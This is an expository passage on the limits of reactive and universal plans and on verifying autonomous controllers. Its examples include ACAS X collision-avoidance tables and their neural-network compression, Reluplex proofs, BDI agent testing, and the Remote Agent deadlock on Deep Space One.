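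Chapman and Schoppers had shown that some structured domains have small universal plans. Bart Selman, in 1994, and Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* in 1996, asked whether all reasonably simple domains do. Selman proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for some blocks-world goal no small, fast universal plan always produces the shortest sequence of actions. This is a limited problem for universal plans, because a robot that doesn't need the shortest sequence can put every block on the table and build from there.

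Jonsson and Bäckström dropped the demand for shortest sequences. In their definition, a universal plan outputs an action the robot can execute, a signal that it has reached the goal, or a signal that it cannot handle the current state. They ask for three properties:

- The plan is small, meaning that its size and working memory grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the domain's description.
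- It is fast, meaning that the time for each decision also grows no faster than a polynomial.
- It is complete, meaning that from every state where the goal is reachable, following the plan leads to the goal in a finite number of steps.

They prove that some domains have no universal plan with all three properties unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of computational problems that starts with P and NP. If it collapsed, all the classes above some level would be the same, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

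The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether true/false values for n variables can satisfy a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₅". No known method solves every such problem quickly. The construction amounts to a panel with n switches and a lamp for each possible clause. Each part of a clause is one of 2n options, so there are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ lamps. Every switch starts in the middle, and the robot can permanently lock it up for true or down for false. The robot can light a lamp once at least one part of its clause is true, and its goal is to light them all. In the starting state for a particular 3SAT problem, the lamps for all clauses not on the list are already lit, so the robot can reach its goal only if some setting of the variables satisfies the whole list.

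No action undoes an earlier one, so the robot finishes or gets stuck within 8n³ + 2n steps. Suppose there were a small, fast and complete plan for each size of panel. Someone could then solve any 3SAT problem by setting up the lamps to match it and following the plan. The plan would signal success if the clauses had a solution, because a complete plan always reaches a reachable goal, and would otherwise signal that it could not go on. A small stored plan for each n would thus solve 3SAT quickly, and Karp and Lipton proved in 1982 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

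The domain is very simple, with actions that only add facts and have at most two preconditions each. The panel is hard because the robot may have to consider the whole list of clauses before it can safely lock the first switch. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, by Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, uses the same construction to show that every solvable state can have a short solution even though no small, fast reactive plan can produce all of these solutions.

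The theorem applies equally to a planner with polynomial limits on its time and memory. Jonsson and Bäckström show that relaxing either limit is enough to avoid the result. An enormous decision tree can store the right action for every state and find it quickly. A planner's advantage is that it can take longer over a hard case. A small planner can work out a shortest solution afresh before each step, using little memory but possibly exponential time. It has to look for shortest solutions because a planner that accepts any solution and replans at every step may undo and redo the same action forever.

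### What the theorem means for a neural network

The theorem is about how plans must grow over a family of ever larger domains. It doesn't show that a single neural policy with fixed weights must fail somewhere, even though such a policy also stores its responses in advance. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström point out in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that it makes no sense to call one universal plan polynomial in time or space, because its input has a fixed size. A delivery network built for one building might handle every situation there.

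The theorem applies to a developer who hopes to solve panels of every size with networks that grow only polynomially. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, at some size there will be a solvable panel on which the network gives up or locks a switch the wrong way. More training would not fix this, because the theorem covers every small, fast plan, including plans that no algorithm could find. But it is a worst-case result, so it doesn't estimate how often a network will meet such a panel or rule out a small network that solves 99% of solvable panels.

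Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, investigated which domains are easy for networks. They studied relational networks, including transformers, which reuse the same weights however many objects there are, much as Schoppers's rules reuse their variables. Their measure of difficulty, called width, applies to problems where an agent can achieve the conditions for an action one at a time. Width is the largest number of conditions already achieved that the agent must keep true while it achieves the next. For example, to lift A off B, a robot first clears A and then empties its hand while keeping A clear. It has one condition to protect, so this rule has width one. A search can solve a problem of width k in time that grows roughly as N^(k+1), where N is the number of possible facts.

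In the blocks world and in Logistics, a standard delivery domain, the width stays constant however many objects there are. A network of fixed breadth can therefore represent a policy for either domain, though it may need more layers as the number of objects grows. Mao and colleagues think that no network of fixed size is likely to solve every level of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates in a warehouse.

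Randomness is another partial solution. Jonsson and colleagues prove that for a restricted but still difficult class of domains, small, fast plans exist if they may choose actions partly at random and if completeness is defined probabilistically. In their experiments, neither the random planner nor a conventional one was consistently faster. But randomness makes the agent harder for an observer to predict, because the same situation no longer always leads to the same action.

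### What an agent can do when it meets a gap

Some domains, such as encounters between two aircraft, are small enough for a full table. In most larger domains, a reactive plan that fits in memory will have gaps. When the agent reaches a gap, it can stop, follow a default rule or call a planner. Suppose the delivery robot now has ten sensors, so its table needs 1,024 rows, and the designer has filled in 900 of them.

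Stopping preserves the bound most reliably. If the 900 rows are safe and standing still is safe in the other 124 situations, the robot never leaves the approved set of behaviours, and an inspector can predict what it will do in a gap. However, the robot gets less done. In the extreme case, a plan that always signals "cannot handle this" achieves nothing, yet it meets Jonsson and Bäckström's definition of a sound plan for any goal it has not already reached. Stopping can also be unsafe. A robot that stops in a fire door keeps the door open, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

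A default rule keeps the robot moving. The rule "turn left" may send it into a wall in some of the 124 situations. With the rule "turn left when the left-hand sensor reads clear, and otherwise wait", the designer can show without examining each situation that the robot never turns towards a detected obstacle. The bound can therefore still hold, though the action may not help to deliver parcels. Ginsberg thought that acting on an approximate plan in this way was reasonable for tasks such as walking or playing a video game, where speed matters more than reflection. A neural network's default is whatever it outputs, so there may be no written rule to check.

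Calling a planner, as Nilsson proposed, gets the most done but weakens the bound most. The 900 rows are as predictable as before, but in other situations the robot may do anything the planner can output, so the designer needs a shield or a hard constraint that holds for all of those outputs. The planner can also affect what happens outside the gaps, because it may leave the robot somewhere the stored rows would never have taken it. A robot that takes 20,000 steps a day and meets a gap only once every thousand steps still calls the planner 20 times a day.

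The planner may also be slow. Jonsson and Bäckström noted in *Incremental Planning* (1995) that finding a new plan after an unexpected event can take as much computation as planning from scratch. The robot therefore needs something safe to do while it waits, so its designer still has to choose between having it stop and giving it a default rule.

This assumes that the agent can tell when it has reached a gap. That is easy with an explicit table, because the row is missing. It is much harder when the plan has an answer for every situation but some of the answers are wrong. Ginsberg observed that an agent can recognise such situations only if someone has labelled them. But a label is a yes/no function of the sensors, so his counting argument applies to it too, and most ways of labelling the situations need an exponentially large circuit. A small monitor can still keep the bound if it flags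 every situation where the plan is wrong and some where it is right, but it will then stop the robot or call the planner more often than necessary.

If the robot stores the planner's answers, as Schoppers's idea of a cache suggests, it will call the planner less and less often. Once it has filled all 124 gaps, it will have 1,024 rows, of which its designer wrote only 900. As with the robot that could rewrite some of its eight rows, checking each new row before storing it preserves the designer's bound on what the robot can do, but not her forecast of what it will do.

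## Collision avoidance in aircraft, a precomputed policy that was formally checked

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers have replaced a small planner with a table. All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS projects both flight paths in straight lines, models a climb and a descent, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

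TCAS combines this calculation with many hand-written rules, which failed in 2002 over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had issued a climb advisory to one aircraft and a descend advisory to the other. The pilot advised to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse the other aircraft's advisory, so both aircraft descended and collided.

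The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X as a successor. ACAS X compares possible manoeuvres before the flight and stores the results. *ACAS X*, a page from the research computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), large drones (ACAS Xu), small drones (ACAS sXu) and helicopters (ACAS Xr).

### Solving the encounter in advance

The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action, and a penalty or reward for each step. In ACAS X, a state includes the aircraft's positions and velocities, and the actions are the advisories. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large penalty. Each alert has a small penalty, and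 reversing an advisory adds a further one.

Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state by working backwards. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

J(s) = min_a [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

where c is the immediate cost and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 1. One step before the aircraft meet, the chance of a collision is 50% without an alert and 10% with a "climb" advisory. The expected costs are 500 and 1 + 100 = 101, so the table stores "climb". The program then uses the value 101 to work out the best action one step earlier. In this way, it accounts for every trajectory without listing them. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

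In flight, the system estimates the state once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, the estimate is a set of possible states with weights. The system looks up each advisory's score in each state, averages the scores by weight and issues the advisory with the best average. Anyone with the table and the state estimate can work out the next advisory, but the reason for it may be less obvious. In a simplified version of the model, the best action is to give no alert when fewer than five seconds remain, presumably because an alert would come too late for the pilot to act on.

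Kochenderfer and colleagues also see an advantage for certification. All the complexity is in the table, so engineers can update the system by loading a new table without changing any code.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

The table for ACAS Xu was much larger. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part of the system that advises horizontal turns. This part uses seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's bearing and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses from five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

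Since each variable multiplies the number of rows, the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores varied smoothly left 120 million states and 600 million scores, which still needed over 2 GB. Certified avionics computers could not hold that much, though they could have held a version under 120 MB. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network with about 600,000 parameters, which took up only 2.4 MB, to reproduce the table's scores. They penalised errors more heavily when these lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. Even so, the network's top-scoring advisory differed from the table's in 2% of the stored states. The network was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories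 and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

They then simulated 10 million encounters. The first set of small networks had a near mid-air collision rate about 25% higher than the table's. After changes to the training, the networks' rate was 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, practically the same as the table's 1.472. The networks reversed their advisories slightly more often than the table did.

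However, compressing the table into a network made the policy harder to inspect. For an exactly known state, the ACAS Xu table uses the nearest stored row, so a program can check every possible response by going through the rows. This method doesn't work for a network, which has no rows and whose output can change anywhere between the points its developers tested.

### How Reluplex checks a region

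In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver to check such networks without relying on sample points. They applied it to an early set of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is either active, passing a positive input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero when the input is negative.

Once the solver fixes each unit as active or inactive, the network is a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can search for an input that violates the required property. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90, so the solver cannot try them all.

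A network with two units shows how it can avoid this. One unit computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the network outputs their sum. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. If the first unit is active, x is at least zero, so the second unit outputs zero and the network outputs x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most zero, so the second unit outputs −x and the network does too, which is also at most 1. Splitting on the first unit also settles the second, so two cases are enough to prove the property for every x in the range.

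Reluplex postpones these splits. It starts with a trial solution that may break the ReLU rule at some units, then repairs those units one at a time, splitting a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, and Katz and colleagues often found that only about 10% of the units had to be split.

One of their properties concerns an intruder flying straight towards the aircraft. The input region is

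- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead;
- an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to the aircraft's own, which is almost exactly opposite;
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

The requirement is that "clear of conflict" never has the best score. Reluplex searched the region for an input that broke this requirement and proved that none existed for any of the 42 networks tested. Katz and colleagues left out three networks for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds.

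| Property | Networks tested | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
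| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and Katz and colleagues expected to fix it by retraining. But a proof covers only the weights the solver checked, so after retraining someone has to prove every property again. A regulator asked to approve a network that kept learning in flight would need new proofs after each update.

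The running times are also hard to predict. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete by building a network that encodes 3SAT, the same problem Jonsson and Bäckström used in their theorem on reactive plans. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed and kept the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

### Whether the aircraft stay apart

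The head-on property limits the network's output but does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. At the speeds the property covers, the gap closes by at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. If they are already at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision will occur whatever the network outputs.

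To show that aircraft stay apart, an engineer has to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the flight path and therefore the next input. Julian and colleagues simulated this loop for a sample of encounters. Katz and colleagues left a closed-loop proof for their networks to future work.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) analysed the closed loop for the table-based version of ACAS X, which gives vertical advisories. For each advisory, they identified a set of starting positions and velocities from which following the advisory would always prevent a near mid-air collision. They proved the result with a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof assumes that both aircraft keep a straight course as seen from above, that the intruder climbs or descends at a constant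 rate, and that the pilot complies within a set time.

They then compared these safe regions with the advisories in the table's 648 billion stored states, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another available advisory met it. Of the 196 billion states where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", about 15 billion, or roughly 8%, were counterexamples.

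Many of these counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X often waits before giving a disruptive advisory and can strengthen or reverse it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore relaxed the condition to accept an advisory if a later one could still prevent a collision. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, or at most 0.14% of the stored states.

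In one of the original counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet above it, and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot does anything, the climbing aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder in 20 seconds. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and no further advisory follows, the aircraft come into conflict at nearly the same altitude. The developers had already found this fault by simulation and were correcting it.

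A counterexample to the relaxed condition is more serious. Both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet above and descending faster, at 3,000 feet per minute. The table advises maintaining the descent. The strongest descent it can advise after that is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to avoid the intruder. An immediate climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison covered only the stored states, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight, and it assumed perfect sensors. But the safety conditions are stricter than necessary, so some counterexamples are not dangerous. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later extended the formal work using hybrid games, which model systems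 where opposing players make choices as the system moves.

The safety condition could also serve as a shield for a planner if some available advisory always met it, but in more than 10 billion of the stored states, none did. The advantage of the table was that Jeannin and colleagues could list its decisions in advance and find the states where those decisions broke the condition.

### Extracting a decision tree

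Another approach is to turn a learned policy into a form that is easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Each branch of the tree compares one input with a threshold, for example to test whether the intruder is closer than 2,000 feet, and each path ends in an action.

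*MAVIPER* (2022) describes the VIPER procedure. In each round, VIPER runs the current tree, records the states it reaches, and labels each one with the action the network would have taken. It then trains a new tree on these examples and those from earlier rounds. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree. Because the examples include states reached through the tree's own mistakes, the tree can learn to recover from them.

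VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would greatly reduce the expected reward. The weight is V*(s) − min_a Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the reward expected if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the reward expected if the agent first takes action a and the network then takes over. The weight is zero if every advisory leads to the same result, and large if a wrong turn causes a collision.

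Each path through the tree covers a box-shaped region of inputs. To check the head-on property, a program would find every path whose box overlaps the property's input region and confirm that none ends in "clear of conflict". It would not have to consider combinations of ReLU states. The tree might still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to deep VIPER trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier imitation method, but that better trade-offs between size and performance are possible.

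Julian and colleagues tried ordinary decision trees for ACAS Xu before turning to networks. Trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advisory in more than 6% of stored states, compared with 2% for the 2.4 MB network. VIPER might do better because it concentrates on serious mistakes, but its proofs would apply only to the tree, so the aircraft would have to fly with the tree even if it performed worse.

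### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex, and teams enter them each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer. When those limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It does much of this in parallel on a graphics processor.

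The 2026 problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, but also VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Tools attempted the VGG16 problems, but this doesn't show that they could prove any property of the network. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because the size of the input region matters. A typical problem for an image classifier is to prove that no small change to one image alters its label. In a region that small, many units may never switch between active and inactive, so the tool has fewer cases to consider. By contrast, the ACAS Xu property about strong turns covered almost the whole range of distances, angles and speeds, and Reluplex timed out on it even though the network had only 300 units. The competition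 allows at most six hours for each set of problems, so a developer who can wait longer may prove more.

Even a successful proof may not apply exactly to the program that runs. Many tools use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while computers round numbers, and different software can round the same calculation differently. The 2026 organisers had to write a separate rule for proposed counterexamples that came within 0.0001 of breaking a property without doing so, because rounding could account for a gap that small. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the aircraft needs.

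Another difficulty with larger networks is describing the input region mathematically. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, so a few inequalities can define "an intruder straight ahead". For a network that receives camera images, no one knows how to define the set of all images that show an aircraft straight ahead. A tool can prove that the network's output stays stable under small changes to a thousand such photographs, but this doesn't establish what the network will do with a new one.

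## Plan libraries and layered controllers in robots and spacecraft

ACAS X makes one kind of decision, so its designers could tabulate the situations in advance. Engineers can rarely do this for a robot or spacecraft with many different jobs. Instead, they often give it a plan library, with one or more plans for each kind of task.

### How a belief-desire-intention agent chooses a plan

The best-known agents with plan libraries are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Their beliefs are stored data about the world, their desires are goals, and their intentions are the plans they are carrying out. The design began with the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky developed in the 1980s. Several later platforms descend from it, including JACK, which companies have used.

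Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, explain the design with an agent that has to get home. Each plan in its library names the event it handles, a condition for using it, and a list of steps:

- Train: usable if the agent believes a train is about to leave. Walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, walk home.
- Bicycle: usable if it isn't raining and the agent has a bicycle. Cycle home.
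- Bus: always usable. Walk to the stop, check that buses are running, catch one, walk home.

Suppose the event "go home" arrives when it is raining and a train is due. All three plans handle this event, but the rain rules out the bicycle. The agent picks one of the other two, say the train, and walks to the station. If the train is late, the second step fails and so does the plan. The agent then checks the conditions of the plans it hasn't tried. If it is still raining, the agent takes the bus. If the buses are on strike but the rain has stopped, it cycles. The goal fails only when no untried plan is usable.

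The agent never compares whole journeys in advance. A planner can simulate the delay and reject the train, whereas the BDI agent finds out about the delay by walking to the station, and it cannot undo the walk. Kaminka's *Rethinking Computational Investments in Planning and Execution* describes such an agent as a plan selector rather than a planner. It fills in the details of its stored plans but usually does not change them while it works.

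To predict the agent's next step, an observer needs its plan library, its current beliefs, the plans it has already tried, and its rule for choosing among usable plans. This is more information than the eight-row table required, but the observer doesn't have to reproduce a search. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) also describes how to use the agent's progress so far to calculate the maximum number of steps the whole task could take.

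### Checking choices against beliefs

Because the programmer supplies the plans before the agent runs, a computer can examine what the agent might do with them. One way to do this is model checking, which automatically searches all of a system's reachable states to establish whether a stated property always holds. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed model-checking methods for BDI agents. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) builds on Gwendolen, a BDI language that works with the model-checking framework MCAPL.

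An engineer might want to prove that the agent going home never starts the bus plan if it believes that the buses are on strike. The library above fails this check because its bus plan is always usable, so an agent that already knows about the strike may still walk to the stop. The model checker would return such a run as a counterexample, and the programmer could add the condition "no known bus strike" to the plan. A second check could then prove that the property holds for every combination of beliefs in the model.

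Dennis and Fisher's approach proves properties of the agent's choices given its beliefs, not of the outcome. The agent might still walk to the stop during a strike it hasn't heard about, and it might not get home. It makes sense to limit the proof to the agent's choices, because the engineer has the agent's whole program but can only approximate the streets, the weather and the bus company. Proving anything about the outcome takes further assumptions about the surroundings, as with the eight-row table.

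*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) formally defines which runs such a proof should consider. Given a plan library and some initial goals, it identifies the runs in which the agent follows its plans, then considers only strategies that always produce such runs. A run in which the agent hails a taxi doesn't count, because no plan in the library includes that action.

### How many runs a small library allows

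The number of remaining runs can still be enormous. Winikoff and Cranefield counted them using goal-plan trees, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan into its actions and subgoals.

Suppose every goal has two usable plans. A plan at the bottom of the tree is a single action. Every other plan consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, a second subgoal and a final action. Any action can fail. If each subgoal can succeed in S ways and fail in F ways, the plan can succeed in

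s = S²

ways, because both subgoals have to succeed. It can fail at any of its five steps, which gives

f = 1 + F + S + S·F + S²

ways of failing. The goal above it succeeds if the first plan works, or if the first fails and the second works. Either plan can come first, so the goal can succeed in

2s + 2·f·s

ways and fail in 2f² ways. A bottom plan has s = f = 1, so a goal with two such plans can succeed in four ways and fail in two. One level up, s = 16 and f = 31, which gives 1,024 ways of succeeding. One more level gives more than six trillion.

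| Levels of goals | Goals in the tree | Actions in the tree | Successful runs if the agent never tries a second plan | Successful runs if it does | Failed runs if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

At a thousand tests a second, testing every successful run in the last row would take about 200 years. An ordinary 62-statement program without loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

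These trees are unrealistically regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a 57-goal workflow from the car maker Daimler. It had about a trillion successful runs if each bottom plan was a single action, and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each had four actions. Its developers had reported difficulty finding conditions that made the agent behave correctly in all their test scenarios.

Most of the growth comes from letting the agent try another plan after a failure. Removing this ability would make the agent easier to test but much less reliable. In a three-level tree with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, if each action fails 5% of the time, the top goal fails 72% of the time when the agent can't try another plan and 0.81% of the time when it can.

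The count exaggerates how unpredictable the agent is in ordinary use, because many of the runs require an implausible series of failures. In the two-level tree, only 426 of the 2,946 successful and failed runs contain two or fewer failed actions. The count also includes both orders in which the agent could try its plans. If the programmer sets the order in advance, anyone who knows which actions fail can trace the run exactly.

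Testing is still hard because each test covers one run, and rare runs are the hardest to produce. A bound can cover all runs at once. If none of the 62 actions can open a fire door, no sequence of them can, so an engineer can check the 62 actions instead of trillions of runs.

Other bounds depend on the order of the actions. Suppose a robot must never leave a medicine cabinet open. One plan opens the cabinet but fails at the next step, and the robot switches to another plan that starts by driving to a different room. Each plan may be safe on its own, so an engineer who checks them separately will miss the problem. Winikoff and Cranefield say they count whole runs because of this kind of dependence on history.

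A model checker can find such an error without checking each run separately, because it merges runs that reach the same state. For the cabinet, it may need to record only whether the door is open, which step the agent has reached and which plans it has tried. But someone has to decide which details to leave out, and the result is reliable only if that decision is sound. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield thought that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real applications.

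### Remote Agent on Deep Space One

By then engineers had applied model checking to part of NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled the spacecraft Deep Space One during two experiments in May 1999. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the agent's parts worked together. Mission controllers gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids for navigation. An on-board planner worked out a schedule of activities, and a program called the executive carried it out. A third program, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model to diagnose faults and suggest repairs.

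The executive worked much like a BDI agent. It broke each activity into commands, and if one method failed, it could try another or request a repair from Livingstone. If it couldn't rescue the plan, it tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. In one test, the engineers simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. The agent could not switch the camera off as planned, so it made a new plan that left the camera on.

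In 1997, two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain what they looked for. A task on the spacecraft might need the camera to stay on, so it would "lock" this property to stop other tasks from changing it. A background program compared the locks with a database of the spacecraft's current condition. The group wanted to prove two things:

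- Every task releases its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property stops holding, every task that relies on it eventually ends.

SPIN found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds, but the group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and properties. Every error they found in the model was also in the code, but they had no proof that the model preserved all the code's errors. The second requirement also concerns the database, so it could hold even while a faulty sensor kept the database wrong.

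### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999. Around seven the next morning, controllers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. Two of the executive's threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) were each waiting for a signal from the other.

The first thread repeatedly checked a counter for a new signal and, if none had arrived, went to sleep until the next one. In flight, the second thread sent its signal after the first had checked the counter but before it went to sleep, so the first missed the signal and slept. The second was waiting for a reply that only the first could send, so neither could continue.

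The programmers had left out a critical section, which would have stopped other threads from running between a thread's check and its going to sleep. The Ames group had used SPIN to find the same mistake in a different part of the executive in 1997. The code that failed in flight was written after that analysis, and the group had been evaluating the method, not approving the whole agent.

More than 300 hours of ground testing had not produced the deadlock, because it depended on exact timing. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a model checker can try them all, while a test run tries only one. After the failure, the Ames group spent a weekend looking for the fault without being told where it was. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and the other built a model of them and used the checker to find the deadlock. People in both teams recognised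 the pattern from 1997, so the trial was not quite blind.

The developers quickly wrote a correction, but mission managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft, because there had been too little time to test it. Instead they ran a new six-hour experiment with the old code, which they thought unlikely to deadlock again. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

The planner had been difficult to test in a different way, because the engineers could not generate every possible plan. Instead, they identified 25 times at which replanning would change the plan's structure and tested 88 starting times at or around them. They estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time from about 0.5% of possible starting times. In flight, it searched in a different order than it had on the ground, which briefly worried the team. The file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft turned out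 to differ from the one they had tested, but the planner still produced a correct plan.

On this flight, the planner surprised its observers but did no harm, while a deadlock in the layer that carried out its plans stopped the experiment. One flight cannot establish which layer is generally riskier, but the deadlock is evidence against the idea that stored responses alone make an agent predictable. The executive's next action depended on the timing of its threads as well as on its plans and observations, so someone who knew only the plans and observations could not have predicted it.

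### Stored routines in an order chosen by a planner

Layered controllers can combine search with stored responses in several ways, and each bounds something different. In Remote Agent, a planner chose the order of activities and the executive supplied the procedures for each one. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described a similar arrangement for reinforcement learning in 1999. They called a stored routine an option and defined it by the states in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. The agent can then plan or learn over whole options, such as "go to the lift", instead of single movements.

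This arrangement bounds what the agent does within each routine. Suppose a delivery robot has ten routines and must always keep its parcel tray shut while moving. If an engineer proves that each routine keeps to this rule whenever it starts with the tray shut, and that it ends with the tray shut too, then every sequence of routines keeps to it. Ten proofs cover all 100,000 sequences of five routines, and all the longer ones. (Developers who hold a language model to a fixed workflow also rely on a limited set of steps, but they fix the order as well.)

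The ten proofs do not limit the order in which the robot runs its routines. It might visit the mail room after it has closed, or spend the day travelling between two lifts. If the robot learns an eleventh routine, someone has to prove that it keeps to the rule, but the other ten proofs remain valid as long as the new routine also leaves the tray shut. If a routine is a neural network, proving that it keeps to the rule involves the difficulties that Katz and colleagues met with ACAS Xu.

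### Targets chosen by a reactive policy

The layers can also be reversed, with a fixed policy choosing where the agent goes and a planner working out how to get there. Saribatur and Eiter (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, study a robot that searches a grid for a missing person. The robot can see along its row and column, and its policy is always to go to the farthest point it can see and reach. In one 3 × 3 grid with obstacles, it starts at square (1,1) and goes to (3,1). From there the farthest reachable point is (1,1), so it goes back and repeats the trip forever without finding the person.

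The policy picks the farthest point and the planner gets the robot there, as both were designed to do. The observer can predict every destination, but the robot still fails at its job. It would avoid this particular loop if it remembered where it had been and ignored those points.

Saribatur and Eiter give a method for finding such failures before the robot is used. It groups states that look the same to the policy. For example, a policy for stacking four labelled blocks might consider only the heights of the stacks. The blocks have 73 arrangements but only five combinations of heights, so a checker can follow the policy through five groups instead of 73 states. Saribatur and Eiter also show that the memory needed to check whether a policy always reaches its goal grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description, but the time may grow exponentially.

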